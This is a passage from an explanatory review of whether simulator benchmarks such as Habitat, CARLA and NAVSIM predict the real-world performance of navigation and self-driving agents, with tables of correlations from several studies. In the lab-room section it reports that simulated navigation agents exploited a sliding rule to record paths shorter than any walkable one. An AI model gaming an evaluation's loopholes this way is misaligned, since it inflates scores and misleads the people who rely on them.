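As ordinary driving improves, unusual situations account for a larger share of failures. Suppose one situation in a thousand is unusual, and a future agent fails in a quarter of those but in only one in 100,000 ordinary ones. The unusual situations would then cause about 25 times as many failures as the ordinary ones. *AutoAgent0* argues more generally that rare interactions can dominate safety because training data contains so few of them. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue on their project page that generalisation matters most in such situations, now that self-driving cars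 are closer to everyday use.

Scenes should count according to how often they occur on real roads, but Fail2Drive's averages do not weight them that way. Almost no driver will ever meet a wall with a road printed on it, while badly parked cars and roadworks with a missing sign or too few cones are common. The score drops in those common scenes are more concerning than the collapse at the wall, although the wall result is the most striking.

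## Whether simulator scores predict real performance

The most direct way to test whether a simulator's scores predict real performance is to run the same agents in the simulator and in the real setting and compare their scores. Researchers usually summarise the comparison with a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line. It runs from 1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (a perfect falling line, where higher scores in one setting go with lower scores in the other). Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the agents in each setting.

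Simulated and real scores can be highly correlated and still differ widely. If three agents succeed in 80%, 85% and 90% of simulated episodes and in 20%, 25% and 30% of real ones, the correlation between the two sets of success rates is 1. The simulator ranks the agents correctly but overstates each one's success rate by 60 percentage points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds that Pearson's correlation can be unstable when the agents have similar real success rates.

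*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can hide failures that occur in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't occur in reality, which creates false alarms. Indoor navigation has examples of both.

### One lab room and its copy

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) compared PointGoal navigation in Habitat with PointGoal navigation in a real 6.5 by 10 m room. They arranged cardboard boxes in the room in three ways and loaded a scan of each arrangement into Habitat. Nine agents then drove a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, through the real room and a simulated LoCoBot through the scans. The agents had trained for 500 million steps in Gibson's buildings and had never seen the room. They differed in their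 sensors (a colour camera, a depth camera, or depth estimated from colour) and training settings.

Each agent attempted five routes three times in each arrangement, for a total of 810 runs across simulation and reality. The real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute. The simulator gave agents error-free GPS, while the real robot used a lidar that located it to within about 7 cm.

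The team first used the settings of the 2019 Habitat Challenge, then looked for settings that gave a higher correlation.

| | 2019 challenge settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Under the challenge settings, all but one of the agents succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. Simulated success rates therefore barely predicted which agent would do better on the robot.

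Much of the problem was sliding, which the challenge allowed. Habitat measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even if that line passed through an obstacle, so an agent that slid around a corner could record a path shorter than any walkable one. The real robot stopped when its bumper touched something. *Out of the Box* (2021), which also moved agents from Habitat to a LoCoBot, likewise reports that simulated agents often exploited sliding.

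Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator by trying sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was no sliding and no random error. The error model came from measurements of a LoCoBot, so they suspected it did not match the conditions in their room. With the tuned settings, many simulated scores came close to the real ones. One colour-camera agent had an SPL of 0.69 under the challenge settings, 0.42 under the tuned ones and 0.44 on the robot.

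However, the team reported the correlation for the same nine agents and room they had used to tune the settings, without an independent check on other agents or another room. The paper allows a partial check because it also gives each agent's SPL in Gibson's validation buildings. Those scores correlate with the robot's at 0.74 under the challenge settings but at only 0.24 under the tuned ones. The three agents that had trained with sliding explain much of the difference. They did well on the robot, with SPLs of 0.58 to 0.64, but scored only 0.32 to 0.36 in Gibson's more cluttered buildings once sliding was off. Nine agents are too few to settle the matter, but the tuning evidently made scores in the simulated copy of the room a good predictor of the robot's performance there, without doing the same for scores in Gibson's buildings.

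The quality of the scan also mattered. When the team deleted 5% of the triangles in the copy, the correlation fell by 23%.

Instruction-following tests mostly still allow sliding, so part of the fault that Kadian and colleagues found remains in current scores.

### Finding objects in six homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three ObjectGoal systems on a Stretch robot in six homes new to the systems. Each system attempted 60 episodes of at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The classical system labels objects on a floor map and explores the nearest unknown area. The modular system builds the same map, but a network trained in simulation chooses where to search. The end-to-end system is a single network that turns camera images and object labels directly into movements.

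| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success in six real homes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81 | 90 |
| Classical | 78 | 80 |
| End-to-end, version used in the homes | 48 | 23 |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77 | Not tested |

The paper reports that the end-to-end system's success rate fell from 77% in simulation to 23% in real homes, but those figures belong to different versions of the system. The version tested in the homes had scored 48% in simulation, so its success rate fell by about half, rather than by the 70% that the paper's figures imply. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its episodes in the one home where the team tried it.

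The team attributes the loss to the difference between scanned and real images. A network trained to outline objects in simulated images scored 0.45 on a standard accuracy measure in simulation and 0.10 on real photographs. The end-to-end system works directly on such images at every step, so its errors accumulate over an episode. The modular system's object detector was trained on real photographs, and the part trained in simulation receives only the finished map, which looks much the same whether the room is real or scanned. Gibson's Goggles network was an earlier attempt to close this gap by making the robot's camera images resemble the simulator's.

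To choose a version for the homes, Gervet and colleagues scanned one home and ran four versions of the end-to-end system in both the home and its simulated copy. Between the first version and the fourth, they matched the simulated camera to the robot's, switched to an object-outlining network trained on real images, and dropped a final stage of reinforcement learning. The success rate in the copy fell with each version, from 80% to 70%, 60% and 50%. In the real home, the versions succeeded in zero, zero, one and three of ten episodes. A difference of three episodes is weak evidence on its own, but a developer who followed the simulated scores would have picked a version that never succeeded in the real home.

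The simulator scores ranked the three systems tested in the homes correctly, with the modular system first and the end-to-end system last, but they were misleading about which version of the end-to-end system to use. The ranking is also less certain than it looks, because the modular system beat the classical one in the homes by only six episodes out of 60.

The modular system did better in the homes than in simulation because many of its simulated failures came from flaws in the scans. It failed in 18.6% of the simulated episodes. In 10.1% of all simulated episodes it failed because it misrecognised objects, often because the scan had made them unrecognisable, and in 5.5% it failed because errors in the scanned geometry left passages too narrow for the planner. Neither problem caused a failure in the homes. Five of the six failures there happened because mirrors and television screens caused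 errors in the depth camera's readings, whereas the simulator assumed perfect depth. A developer who worked through the simulated failures would have spent the effort mostly on problems that did not occur in the homes.

### Following instructions outside the simulator

Systems have improved a great deal since 2022, but the difference between the two kinds remained in July 2026. Wang and colleagues at Tongji University tested two recent systems on a wheeled robot in ten places, including laboratories, cafés, libraries, homes and a garden. CLASH picks its next waypoint from a 360-degree camera image, and separate software drives the robot there using a lidar map. JanusVLN turns images from a single forward-facing camera directly into steps and turns. Both systems attempted the same 100 instructions from the same starting points.

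| | CLASH | JanusVLN |
|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation (%) | 66 | 61 |
| Success on the robot, all 100 instructions (%) | 51 | 22 |
| Success on the robot, 70 step-by-step instructions (%) | 63 | 21 |
| Success on the robot with a correct stopping place (%) | 37 | 17 |
| Runs that ended in a collision (%) | 7 | 51 |

The gap between CLASH and JanusVLN was five points in simulation and 29 on the robot. Differences in the instructions help to explain this. The simulated benchmark uses step-by-step instructions, such as to leave the room and walk straight on to the sink. On the robot, 20 of the 100 instructions only implied the goal ("I'm feeling tired. Take me to the bed"), and ten required the robot to turn back partway. The paper reports separate results for these two kinds, from which the results for the 70 ordinary instructions can be calculated. On those 70, CLASH did almost as well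 as in simulation. The harder instructions account for most of CLASH's drop in score, but for none of JanusVLN's.

Collisions account for much of JanusVLN's performance loss. The team stopped a run at the first collision, whereas a simulated agent that touches a wall can usually slide along it and still succeed. CLASH's few collisions happened in two of the ten places, at steps too low for the lidar to detect.

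The last success measure in the table counts a stop only if the robot is within 3 m of the goal and in a place that fits the instruction. For example, a robot told to leave a room that stops just inside the door can succeed under the usual rule but fails under this one. The stricter rule lowered CLASH's score by 14 points. Simulated tests rarely apply it because it is hard to check automatically whether a stopping place fits an instruction.

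The real places have no simulated copies, so this evaluation is not a paired test like the one in the lab room. The two systems also had different sensors, so it is unclear how much of CLASH's advantage comes from its design and how much from its lidar and wider view. Two systems are too few to establish a correlation between simulator scores and real performance.

A simulator can overstate or understate an agent's real performance depending on how it handles collisions. *GASE* (2026) ran the navigation model Uni-NaVid in a real bar and in a Gaussian-splat reconstruction of it. The success rate was lower in the reconstruction, because its collision rules were stricter than the limits the real furniture imposed.

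The strongest recent correlations between simulated and real performance come from robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real tasks, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. *DREAM* (2026) tested three control programs on two tasks, both in a reconstructed scene and on the real robot. The reconstruction always ranked the programs correctly, but its success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case. Picking up an object involves a small area that a simulator can copy closely, so these results do not show that a scanned building would predict navigation equally well.

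### Recorded roads against simulated ones

Testing many driving agents on public roads is expensive and dangerous, so driving researchers more often compare one benchmark with another. NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark built from recordings of real drives. The agent receives real sensor data and plans the next four seconds. The software then checks the plan against the recording, in which the other road users do whatever they did on the day, regardless of the plan. The overall score is

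$$\text{PDM score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the car's fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. TTC measures time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. Failing NC or DAC lowers the whole score.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at Bosch asked whether these scores predict closed-loop driving performance in CARLA. They collected published results for 15 methods, eight of which had complete figures on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

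| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| Overall PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

The overall score put 25 of the 28 pairs of methods in the right order. A simpler score that multiplies only collision avoidance, drivable area and progress did equally well.

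Plain trajectory error, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one, was not a useful predictor of the driving score. The recorded paths came from an expert program's drives in CARLA. Over seven methods, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between this error and the driving score, although its own table of results gives −0.14. Neither value differs significantly from zero. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

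The eight methods differed little on collision avoidance, scoring between 97.8 and 99.5, but ranged from 78.7 to 91.3 on progress. The lower correlation for collision avoidance therefore doesn't show that avoiding collisions matters less than making progress. SafeDrive also has a large influence on the result, because it had the best collision score of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.67 for collision avoidance and from 0.83 to 0.89 for progress, so progress remains the better predictor, but by a smaller margin.

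With only eight methods, even the correlation of 0.90 has a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to nearly 1 by a conventional calculation. The figures also come from published papers, not new runs. Wang and colleagues note that the driving score of one unchanged model can vary by about 5 points between runs, and that the methods differ in sensors and network design as well as planning.

The study also does not show that either benchmark predicts real driving. NAVSIM uses real images but never carries out the agent's plan on a car, and Bench2Drive's cars drive only in CARLA.

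*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reran real drives by one driving system at NVIDIA in a simulator that reconstructs the scenes from recordings. Across 138 drives through intersections and 75 on curving roads, the simulated and real values correlated above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest other vehicle and the distance from the centre of the lane. Because the test used only one driving system, it compares results across scenes but doesn't compare different agents.

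The study uses this agreement to get more information out of a few real drives. It runs the simulator on many extra scenes and uses the results to correct the average from the real ones. If n scenes have both a real and a simulated result, and k more have only a simulated one, the uncertainty (variance) of the corrected average is

$$\text{Var}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

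where σ² is the variance between real drives and ρ is the correlation. For the intersections, n was 138 and k was 781. With the measured correlation of 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle, the formula gives about 84% less variance than the real drives alone, and the team measured 83%. With a correlation of 0.6 the reduction would be only about 31%, so a simulator has to agree closely with reality to replace many real tests. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07, the method saved almost nothing.

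That simulator is not CARLA. All the drives came from the same driving system, so the result does not show whether a system that scores better in simulation is a better driver.

### CARLA scores and real cars

No study appears to rank the same agents by both their CARLA scores and their driving in full-size cars. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies in its field are done only in simulation. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) presents a method for transferring a driving agent trained in CARLA to a full-size vehicle without real-world training, but it does not aim to test whether CARLA's rankings hold on the road.

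*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares measures computed from recordings with driving in CARLA on the Longest6 routes and with driving by a converted radio-controlled car. The CARLA model uses a camera and lidar, but the model on the small car uses only a camera, so the two sets of drives test different agents.

Another study with a small car suggests that simulators are most likely to go wrong in their sensor data. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a car on indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the tests in a simulated copy, using a different simulator from CARLA. They also tried two partly real setups. In one, the physical car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, it received its own sensor data with simulated obstacles added. Serious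 failures often took different forms in different setups, and errors in the simulated sensor data mattered more than errors in how the car responded to its controls. The setup with real sensor data reproduced the real failures best, which fits what happened to the end-to-end systems indoors.

In *PCLA-Bridge*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026) present a tool that runs CARLA agents without CARLA. Given recorded images from real streets, one agent steered correctly through a left turn but hardly pressed the accelerator. They also measured how far eight agents got along their routes in three other simulators, with two scenes in each. TransFuser v5 drove 163 m in the first AWSIM scene, farther than any other agent, but only 13 m in the first AlpaSim scene, less than any other. SimLingo did not move in the same AWSIM scene but drove 80 m in the AlpaSim one, level with the best.

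AlpaSim supplies no lidar data, which may explain TransFuser v5's result there. Six scenes are also too few to rank eight agents. Still, if the ranking changes this much between simulators, CARLA's ranking may well change on a real road too. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues plan to test their tool on a physical vehicle.

Some researchers try to make CARLA more realistic. *DriveE2E* (2025) argues that hand-configured traffic limits how well CARLA benchmarks reflect actual driving. It rebuilds 15 real intersections in CARLA and fills them with 800 traffic situations taken from 100 hours of video. More realistic traffic removes one likely source of error, but only a test with real cars could show whether the scores predict real driving better.

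Gerstenecker and colleagues found that changes to familiar CARLA scenes cut learned drivers' success rates by about a fifth, but they do not argue that results from their benchmark, Fail2Drive, transfer directly to real roads. They defend testing in simulation by arguing that staging dangerous situations on real roads at a large scale is often infeasible, too expensive or unsafe.
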